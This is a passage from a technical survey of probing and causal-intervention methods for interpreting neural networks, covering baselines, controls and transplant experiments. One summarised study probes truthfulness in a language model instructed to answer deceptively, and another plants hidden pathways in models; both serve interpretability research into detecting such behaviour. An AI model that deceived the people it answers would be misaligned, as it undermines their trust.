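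Another objection to control tasks is that selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialized model. Changing the model should have made no difference if the control measured only the probe. Hewitt and Liang's control scores also vary between layers, from 65 to 71 percent.

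The choice between a strong probe and a linear one depends partly on the question. A strong probe is better for testing whether a hidden state contains the walker's position at all, and a linear probe is better for testing whether the next layer could read it directly. Comparisons of training objectives across layers are mainly about direct readability, so a linear probe is the better default, with a stronger probe to check the cases where it fails.

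### What an untrained network passes along

Even with random weights, attention mixes earlier tokens into each position, and the residual stream carries the current token to later layers. A probe can use this mixture to score well, as it does on the untrained network in the table (96.3 percent). Researchers therefore usually fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the model as a control.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) uses two copies of the model, one with only the layers above the embeddings reset and the other with the embeddings reset too. The choice between them matters when the current token reveals most of the state.

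A probe can score higher on a trained model than on an untrained one because of information in the trained embeddings, not the transformer layers. An informal study from June 2026 had this problem. It trained small transformers, with at most 13 million parameters, on seven kinds of data, including routes through London, Manhattan and Boston. Probes for the current location scored 0.51 to 0.55 higher on the trained models than on untrained ones, but most of this information was already in the embeddings. When the author transplanted hidden states between routes to see whether the model's next step changed accordingly, the embeddings alone accounted for 0.74 of a total effect of 0.94. Training had apparently encoded in them which places occur near each other in routes. The untrained models had random embeddings without this information, so the comparison wrongly attributed it to the transformer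 layers. A baseline that kept the trained embeddings and reset only the layers would have avoided this.

### Word statistics

The same study also trained models on data with the tokens shuffled, either within each sequence or across the whole dataset. For records of aircraft flights, transplanting the hidden state for a phase such as climb or descent had an effect of 0.47 with the real data, 0.31 with shuffling within flights, and 0.00 with shuffling across the dataset. Much of the effect therefore came from which tokens occur together, regardless of their order.

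Retraining a large language model on shuffled text is rarely practical, so researchers usually compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. In an unusually thorough comparison, *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes for a text's authorship with classifiers that use short runs of characters, short runs of words, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, or the average of the input embeddings.

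Checking for a few keywords is a weaker control. *World Properties without World Models* reran published analyses but replaced the models' activations with static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. The static embeddings also passed the controls that the original studies had used to rule out word statistics, including keyword baselines and texts that never name the target state, so a probe that passes those controls may still be relying on word statistics.

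Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, made this comparison for a changing world state. Their agent, the language model Qwen3-8B, had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The transcript gave each file's initial lock. Background events then announced that a file's lock had been toggled, without giving its new value. Linear probes at the last token before the agent's reply predicted the four locks, with these average results on held-out episodes:

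| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replaying every event | 1.000 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.791 |
| Text classifier | 0.775 |
| Last lock value written in the transcript | 0.760 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.490 |

The text classifier is a logistic regression on word frequencies, with rarer words weighted more heavily. The probe beat it by only 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.4 to 3.7. The probe would have looked successful if it had been compared only with the shuffled-label control, because it scored 30 points higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones.

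Two methods with similar accuracy may still use different information, so testing cases where the text is out of date is more revealing. Mouseli and Moayedi scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random locked case above a random unlocked one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.83 to 0.97 when no toggle had followed the last written value, but only 0.47 to 0.69 when an odd number of toggles had made that value out of date. Overall accuracy was also nearly the same at every layer, so the probe curve gave no sign that the model was working out the effect of the toggles as depth increased.

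### State that follows from token position

A walker that always starts at the same entrance is still near it after two steps. A probe can therefore predict the walker's location partly from the step number, which the model's position information supplies. The simplest control is to fit and test the probe at a single step, so that the step number is the same for every example.

A probe fitted to a single step could still succeed by reading a format that doesn't work at other steps, as with disc colour in Othello. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead keeps all positions together and uses two controls that change the labels. One gives every hidden state at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among the hidden states at each position, which leaves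 each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they could distinguish successes from failures at the same position.

### An upcoming state that resembles the current one

A probe for an upcoming state can pass all these controls without finding any lookahead. Suppose that the walker stays on the same square 80 percent of the time, and that a probe reads its current square with 95 percent accuracy. If the probe's errors are independent of movement, using its answer as a prediction of the next square gives an accuracy of about

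$$0.80\times0.95=0.76$$

A wrong answer might occasionally match the square the walker moves to next, but this can add at most one point. A probe's 76 percent accuracy at predicting the next square is therefore not evidence of lookahead.

The errors may not be independent of movement. Suppose that the probe is 97.5 percent accurate when the walker is about to stay and 85 percent accurate when it is about to move. Its overall accuracy is still 95 percent, but copying its answer forward now scores 78 percent. It is therefore better to measure this copy-forward baseline than to calculate it from averages. The researcher takes the answers of the current-state probe on held-out walks, scores them against the state $k$ steps later, and subtracts:

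$$\text{gain}_k=\text{Acc}(\text{probe for }s_{t+k})-\text{Acc}(\hat s_t\text{ used as a prediction of }s_{t+k})$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the current-state probe's answer. If a probe for the next square scores 79 percent, its gain is 3 points in the original example and 1 point in the one with uneven errors.

A stronger baseline also allows for the walker's usual movements. If $p_t(i)$ is the probability that the current-state probe gives to square $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is the share of training steps from $i$ that lead to $j$, the prediction is

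$$\hat p_{t+1}(j)=\sum_i p_t(i)\,M_{ij}$$

A probe that beats this baseline probably has information about where this particular walk is going, beyond the walker's current position and what it usually does there. Reporting accuracy separately for steps on which the walker moves also helps, because copying nearly always fails on those steps. But a probe that always predicted a move could do well on them, so this should not be the only score reported.

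The baseline of copying the current position forward also becomes less accurate with distance. The walker stays put for three steps in a row about 51 percent of the time, so copying scores about 49 percent three steps ahead, not counting walks that leave and return. A smooth decline in probe accuracy with distance therefore need not reflect how far ahead the model predicts.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline can change how far ahead probes appear to predict. Four language models wrote 500 stories each. Another model marked the main events and labeled each one by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. The score was average precision, which summarizes how well a probe ranks events with a label above those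 without it.

The researchers compared the probes with always predicting each label's overall frequency, and with two classifiers that used embeddings of the story so far. One classifier used a single embedding of all of that text, and the other used the average of separate embeddings of its parts. The table shows the probes' gains over label frequency and over the better of the two classifiers.

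| Model | Next event, over frequency | Next event, over text | Four events ahead, over frequency | Four events ahead, over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.026 |
| Qwen | 0.213 | 0.041 | 0.102 | −0.017 |
| Gemma | 0.282 | 0.081 | 0.160 | −0.022 |
| Mistral | 0.190 | 0.081 | 0.075 | −0.019 |

In every model, the probes did better than label frequency at predicting up to at least four events ahead, but they had a statistically significant advantage over the text classifiers only for the next event. That advantage means that a linear probe can extract the information more easily from the hidden states than from the text classifiers' embeddings. It doesn't mean the hidden states contain something missing from the text, because the model computes them from the prompt and the text.

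Jung and colleagues did not include a baseline that copies the current event's labels forward to the next event. This matters if, for example, one quarrel between characters tends to follow another. Their closest test used only the last three sentences, which should mostly describe the current event, and the probes still predicted the next event better, by 0.03 to 0.10. A more direct test would predict the next event's labels from the current event's labels, then measure how much the hidden states add.

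### Two features that should have been absent

The June 2026 study also tested the claim that models encode only the information needed to predict the next token. A result on Bach's music had seemed to support this claim. A probe for the beat within the bar, which the author considered unnecessary for predicting the next note, scored only 0.006 higher on the trained model than on the untrained one. But the author came up with that explanation after seeing the result. For two further domains, the author publicly posted numerical predictions before training the models.

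In the first of these domains, a transformer learned to write paths through 8 × 8 mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, not on where the path began, so the author predicted that a probe for the starting cell would beat the untrained baseline by at most 0.10 late in the path. The probe beat the baseline by 0.15, with an accuracy of 0.20 against 0.05. The author then proposed that attention carries distinctive early tokens forward even when they don't help predict the next step.

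The next test used web-server logs. Probes could read the size category of a session's first request, with a gain of 0.17, as expected under this revised explanation. They could also read the running count of large responses, with a gain of 0.29. This was not expected, because the model would have to compute the count and was thought not to need it. Position could account for some of this gain, since the count tends to rise with position and the trained model represents position more sharply than the untrained one. But the gain was still 0.22 under the strictest control for position.

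These results are evidence against the strict claim, at least in small models. They fit the finding by Rofin and colleagues that sharing weights across positions can create features at positions where they aren't needed to predict the next token. The claim also failed in the other direction, because the author expected a measure of distance in the maze to be readable, but it was not.

The evidence is still limited. A probe with 20 percent accuracy on the starting cell is usually wrong, and the probes were nonlinear, so they could do some computation of their own. It is also hard to establish that a variable is useless for predicting the next token. For example, a web session with many large responses may be likely to produce another, and then the count would help. The author gave the revised explanation only about a 40 percent chance of passing the next serious test.

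How useful information is for predicting the next token doesn't reliably predict whether a probe will find it. If a probe can read the walker's starting square from a next-token model, we can't conclude that predicting the next token requires it. We also can't attribute the same result in a multi-token prediction (MTP) model to the longer horizon without checking the next-token model.

### When a low score is misleading

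Controls reduce false positives, but a probe can also miss information that the model has. Hewitt and Liang found a possible example when they trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9 percent, while a simpler one that is linear in each of the two words' vectors scored 89.0 percent. After they adjusted both probes for selectivity, the scores were 92.8 and 91.0 percent. Some of the grammatical information therefore seems to be nonlinear, but part of the original gap came from how they had fitted the probes. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), a study of state tracking, suitably limits its conclusion to the linear probes it used.

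A distant target can also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the hidden state. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, argue that a probe's loss depends partly on the complexity and scale of its target. Instead of using probes, they compressed groups of hidden states into discrete codes and measured the mutual information between codes for earlier and later parts of a sequence. On tasks that required a longer horizon, hidden states from before the output contained information about tokens beyond the next one, and multi-token prediction made models modestly less short-sighted. This method doesn't require choosing a target, but it also doesn't identify what information is shared, and two parts of a text could share information because they are about the same subject, without any lookahead.

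The information may also be at another token, or the model may not have computed it yet. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B directly about locks whose last written value was out of date. Its answers had an AUROC of 0.28 without written reasoning and 0.77 after it. The first score is worse than chance because the model favoured the old value. A probe applied before the reasoning would miss anything the model works out while writing it.

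They also copied hidden states between transcripts that differed in one file's lock. When the model had to answer a question about the lock, most of the effect in the middle layers came from the question's tokens, but tokens from the earlier history mattered much more when it had to issue a command. A probe at a single token could therefore miss lock information that the model uses from elsewhere in the transcript.

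## Testing whether the model uses the decoded state

Even if a probe reads the grid walker's position from layer 4 and passes every control for false positives, the model might predict the next wall report without using that position, for example from the last few tokens. To test this, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs and check whether the output changes as it would if the model used the position.

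### Readable, robust and in use

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) separate three claims that researchers often make with the word "represents". Weak decodability means that a linear probe can predict the variable on new inputs of the same kind. Strong decodability means that the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer when the researcher changes whatever the variable depends on. Steerability, the strongest claim, means that editing the hidden state along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would if the variable really had the new value. When every walk begins at the same entrance, a probe can rely on the step number, in which case it might show only weak decodability.

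They tested all three on π0.5, a robot controller built on a pretrained model of images and text. The variable was task progress, measured as the share of the episode remaining. A linear probe on an early layer predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.95. When the researchers changed the instruction from putting the pear on the plate to putting the apple there, they expected the probe's output to indicate no progress, but it hardly changed. A new probe on a later layer, trained partly on swapped instructions, did respond to the change, though its $R^2$ on ordinary episodes was only 0.33.

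The original probe may have matched the robot's behavior more closely than this suggests. In a separate test, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes after the instruction named a different one, so progress on the original task was arguably the correct output for the probe.

### Erasing, adding and transplanting

If a probe has the weight vector $w$, a researcher can erase its direction from a hidden state $h$ by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

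$$h_{\text{erased}}=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Now $w\cdot h_{\text{erased}}=0$ for every input, so the probe gives the same output wherever the walker is. If the predictions get worse, the model probably used something along that direction. If they don't, the model may still use the position, because the hidden state could also store it along a direction that this probe didn't rely on. Researchers can check for other such directions by fitting a new probe after each erasure and erasing again until no linear probe succeeds. But each further erasure also removes unrelated information, so a drop in performance becomes harder to interpret.

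Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, erased only parts of a probe direction. Their probe read truthfulness from Gemma 2, a language model they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which expresses a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each feature. Only about 12 percent of the top features appeared in both rankings.

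Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 percent of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed the probe's score more but flipped only 6 percent of the answers, and removing 16 random features flipped 1 percent. Part of the shared features' larger effect is expected, because the researchers chose them for their effect on the answer. The difference also shrank when the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, where removing the shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent.

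Tiwari and colleagues also chose features in a third way, which is more informative because it did not use the model's answers. They selected the features that contributed most to the probe's score on real inputs. A feature's contribution depends on how active it is as well as on its direction. Removing 16 features chosen this way flipped 17.6 percent of answers, compared with 6.1 percent for the 16 features best aligned with the probe's direction. A feature can point almost exactly along that direction but be inactive on nearly every input, so that removing it rarely changes anything.

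They also checked for side effects. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and removing the shared features reduced the hidden state's length by only 5.7 percent on average. Without such checks, an edit that broke the model could be mistaken for evidence that the model used the erased direction.

Adding a direction tests whether the model responds to a new value. To change the decoded value from $s$ to $s'$, Bhardwaj and colleagues used

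$$\tilde h=h+\frac{s'-s}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

which raises the probe's output by exactly $s'-s$. They used it to move the robot's decoded progress forward by a fifth of an episode. Probes on later layers registered no change, and the robot's actions didn't match those from the later point in the demonstration. This result covers one direction at one layer with an edit of one size, so a larger edit or edits at several layers might still work.

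Transplanting, the patching that Li, Guo and Andreas used to trace reorderings, does not need a probe. For the walker, the researcher could copy in a hidden state from a walk that ends on a different square. The model really produces this vector, but the vector also contains everything else encoded in that state, including the step number and any preference for the next move. Transplanting the last hidden state would always make the output match the other run, because the next-token probabilities depend only on that vector, so the change would not be evidence that the model uses the position.

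### Replacing one cube with another

Gupta and colleagues used erasing and adding together to compare models trained on Rubik's Cube moves with models also trained on state labels. For each of 36,440 positions on the 2×2×2 cube, they chose a target cube that was just as far from being solved but shared no good next move with the real one. They then edited the hidden state so that the probes read the target's colours:

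$$h'=\Big(I-\sum_{i=1}^{24}\frac{v_iv_i^\top}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\Big)h+\sum_{i=1}^{24}\alpha_i\tilde v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the probe's weight vector for the current colour of square $i$, and $\tilde v_i$ is its vector for the target colour. The bracket removes the 24 current colours, and the last sum adds the 24 target colours. The researchers increased each strength $\alpha_i$ until the probe's score for the target colour exceeded its score for every other colour by a set margin, then rescaled the vector to its original length. They made this edit at layers 5 to 7 of 8 on the small cube and 9 to 15 of 16 on the large one. An edit succeeded if the model's top move brought the target cube one step closer to being solved.

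On both cubes, the edits succeeded more often in the two kinds of state-trained model than in the model trained only on moves. They also shifted more probability towards moves that suited the target. The original and target states shared no good move, so an edit could not count as a success if the model still chose a good move for the original state.

Some successes could still be due to luck. One corner of the small cube stays fixed, so there are three faces to turn and three ways to turn each, for nine possible moves. If the edit made the model choose among them at random, its move would suit the target at least one time in nine. Adding random vectors of the same size as the edit would measure how often this happens, but Gupta and colleagues don't report such a control.

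The formula can also remove too much. It subtracts each colour's component separately, which is exact only if the 24 vectors are at right angles to one another. If two of them pointed the same way, the edit would subtract their shared component $c$ twice and leave $c-2c=-c$, reversing it instead of removing it. Some overlap is likely because squares on the same corner piece move together. If the vectors $v_i$ are linearly independent and form the columns of a matrix $V$, the exact removal is $I-V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$.

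The comparison between models is also difficult because the edits depend on the probes. Each edit makes the probes output the target cube, but this is weaker evidence of a successful edit in the moves-only model, whose probes are less accurate. That model's lower success rate could mean that it relies less on the state, or only that the researchers edited along poorer directions. Transplanting hidden states from a run on the target cube would avoid the probes, but it would also carry over the next move. Researchers would therefore have to look for a layer where the state is already present but the choice of move is not.

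The results are still good evidence that the state-trained models can choose moves from the colours the probes decode. A random disturbance would be unlikely to favour the target's moves more strongly in exactly the models with better state readout. But the experiment measures responses to edited hidden states, and the edits can trigger computation that never happens in an ordinary run.

### Edits outside the natural range

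In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show by proof and experiment that common interventions often produce hidden states that the model would never produce by itself. In their simplest case, the natural hidden states fill a disc of radius $r$. An intervention combines the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ to produce $(r,r)$. The two original points are on the edge of the disc, but $(r,r)$ is outside it, $1.41r$ from the centre.

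Such a departure can be harmless. If a later layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv=0$ leaves the result unchanged. The departure is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. For example, a unit might compute $\max(0,x-5)$ and push the output towards "north", in a model where $x$ never exceeds 4 on any real walk. The unit outputs 0 on every real walk. An edit that raises $x$ to 8 makes it output 3, and the model goes north, as the researcher expected for the new position. The experiment would look like a success, even though the unit never affects the model's output on real walks.

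One response is to keep edits close to natural hidden states. Grant and colleagues added a loss that penalises the distance between edited and natural vectors. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this kept the edited vectors closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes moving hidden states along the curved surface where natural ones lie, instead of in a straight line. For example, if a walker's positions in a ring-shaped corridor form a circle in the hidden states, a straight line between opposite sides crosses the empty centre, while a path along the circle passes through real positions.

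But keeping an edit close to natural hidden states may not be enough. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural hidden states identified these edits with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46. Values below 0.5 mean that successful edits that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural hidden states than those that didn't.

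Liu and Chen did better by rerunning the edited model while holding each neuron after the edit within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. If this removed the support for the answer, the answer had depended on unusual activity. The test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

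The risk is greatest when researchers search for an edit that produces the expected answer. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 percent of one such method's successes came mainly through planted pathways, in models where the test could detect those pathways. Probe directions carry less of this risk because researchers fit them to state labels, not to the model's output. However, Gupta and colleagues chose the margin that gave the highest average success across the three kinds of training, which is a mild form of the same search.

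In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, with nothing planted, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits depended on neurons outside their usual range. But in Qwen2.5, about 30 percent of successful edits on a grammar task depended on such neurons when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carry the real signal. Hidden pathways therefore seem rare in ordinary edits of these models, although the test would miss pathways that work through unusual combinations.

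### Counting objects in images

A probe may decode a variable best at one layer while the model uses it at another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared these layers in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count the objects in an image. The model divides the image into patches, each with its own hidden state, and produces its answer from an extra token called CLS.

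One experiment used pairs of images, for example one with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square. In the middle layers, copying the square's hidden state from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The square was present in both images, so its hidden state must have carried some information about the total. Linear probes on the object patches recovered the count poorly at those layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate, but copying the patches' hidden states no longer had any effect.

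| Token | Middle layers: probe | Middle layers: transplant | Final layers: probe | Final layers: transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Weak | Changes the count | Over 90% | No effect |
| CLS | About 90% | No effect | High | Changes the count |

The architecture explains part of this pattern. The answer comes from CLS, so changing the object patches after the last layer can't affect it. In the middle layers, attention is probably still adding information from the patches to CLS, which could overwrite whatever the researchers transplanted.

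A test with more objects suggests why the probes did poorly in the middle layers. Copying one object's hidden state from a four-object image into a one-object image changed the answer to 2, not 4. Each patch may therefore contribute only part of the evidence for the total, enough to shift the answer but not enough for a probe to read the full count from one patch. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of images, all with the same trained model.

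Similarly, for a language model trained on walks, an objective might make position much easier to decode from the top layers without changing how the model predicts the next wall report, if that prediction depends on lower layers.

### Planning a rhyme

*Where's the Plan?* tested whether probes could decode the rhyming word early in ordinary language models completing rhyming couplets, and whether the models used that information. The rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. At that distance, the probes on general text had fallen to the token-frequency baseline, but in the couplets, probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word far better than the baseline. This was true of the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. In Gemma 3, the advantage of a probe at the line break over one at the first word of the new line grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38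 in the largest.

The transplants gave different results. The experimenters gave the model a first line ending in "fright" and copied in hidden states from the same line ending in "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that rhymed with "fear" when they replaced the hidden states at every layer.

| Model | Transplant at the last word of the line | Transplant at the line break |
|---|---|---|
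| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |

Intervening at the line break had an effect only in the largest Gemma model. When the experimenters replaced one layer at a time in this model, the effect at the last word fell sharply around layer 30, while the effect at the line break rose to a peak of 63 percent at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 seem to move the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only what those heads passed to the line break produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, while changing random heads never did.

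The transplants probably did not work by disrupting the model, because replacing the hidden state at the last word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme. Steering the models by adding the average difference between two rhyme groups gave the same result as the transplants for all three large models. But the main transplants used only five pairs of lines, and the 95 percent interval for the peak runs from 48 to 78 percent.

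The failed transplants show that the rhyme at the line break can't redirect the other models by itself, even though a probe decodes it well. This doesn't rule out planning, because these models can still attend to the last word of the first line, which keeps its original rhyme and may outweigh the altered line break. For the Gemma model, *Where's the Plan?* leaves open whether the rhyme at the line break normally influences later tokens or does so only after a transplant. Erasing the rhyme there in an ordinary run would help test this.

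### Equal readout, unequal success

Which properties of a hidden state matter depends on the computation that uses it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* gives a clear example from outside language. It compares block-pushing models whose success varied by 43 percentage points even though their probe scores were nearly equal. The planner tries many action sequences, predicts the hidden state $\hat z$ that each would lead to, and prefers the sequence with the smallest distance $\lVert\hat z-z_g\rVert$ to the goal's hidden state, $z_g$. All the models learned to predict the next hidden state, and three had extra losses.

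| Extra losses | $R^2$ for the true state | Agreement between predicted and real ranking of plans | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49.3 |
| Action between two states | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64.0 |
| That action, action towards the goal, reward and value | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71.3 |
| That action and action towards the goal | 0.90 | 0.41 | 92.7 |

The agreement score is the rank correlation, across 64 random plans, between the distances the planner uses and how close each plan actually comes to the goal.

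It is easy to see how a probe could miss this. If an invertible matrix $A$ stretches the hidden states, so that $z'=Az$, a probe with the weights $(A^\top)^{-1}w$ gives exactly the same predictions as before:

$$\big((A^\top)^{-1}w\big)\cdot Az=w\cdot z$$

However, the distances change from $\lVert\hat z-z_g\rVert$ to $\lVert A(\hat z-z_g)\rVert$. If $A$ multiplies an irrelevant coordinate by ten, the planner will reject plans that put the block in the right place but differ from the goal in that coordinate.

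This explains only part of the result. The versions with 64.0 and 92.7 percent success ranked random plans about equally well, so something else must account for the difference in their success rates. Each version was trained only once, with a single pass through the data. After ten passes, the best version reached 98.7 percent, compared with a published 96 percent for the basic model, so much of the original gap may have come from how quickly each objective took effect. The reward and value targets in the third row used the wrong coordinates, so that row doesn't show how well training with correct ones would work.

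### An answer that the output layer does not yet express

In a language model, the last hidden state may already contain an answer that the output matrix can't turn into the right token. To complete "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to prefer "are" to "is", which depends on the sign of

$$h\cdot(u_{\text{are}}-u_{\text{is}})$$

where $u_{\text{are}}$ and $u_{\text{is}}$ are the columns of the output matrix for the two words. A probe can use any direction that separates singular from plural subjects, but for this choice the model has only the one direction given by the difference between the columns.

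He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, compared what a probe could decode with what the model did throughout the training of Pythia. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe for singular or plural was nearly perfect by step 512, about 0.4 percent of the way through training, while the model's own choice of verb was at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens and on random vectors stayed near chance, so neither the words nor the probe's flexibility explains the result.

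To test whether the output matrix had lagged behind the hidden states in training, they decoded the same hidden states with output matrices from other stages of training. At step 512, none of the matrices from intermediate stages raised verb-choice accuracy above chance. In a smaller Pythia model at step 1,000, the final matrix raised accuracy from 80.0 to 92.5 percent. But when they rotated the final matrix to match the orientation of the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 percent, so the improvement depended on how the matrix was oriented relative to the hidden states.

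How fast the output matrix learns affects the delay. He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in that speed, and probed for how common the next token was. The gap between the probe and the model's output closed by step 1,024 at the normal and faster speeds, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal speed. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The delay mainly affects early training, so it matters most for experiments that compare objectives in briefly trained models. Two such models could differ in their outputs even if their hidden states made the same information available.
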